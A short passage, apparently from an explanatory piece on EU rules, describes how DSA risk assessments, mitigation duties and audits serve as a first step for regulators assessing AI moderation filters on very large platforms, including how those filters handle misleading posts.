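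For AI built into very large platforms, the 2026 regulation makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation duties and independent audits the first step in assessing the system. These DSA requirements apply whether or not moderation counts as high-risk, so regulators who want to know how a large platform's filter performs on posts written to mislead it can start with them, without waiting for December 2027.
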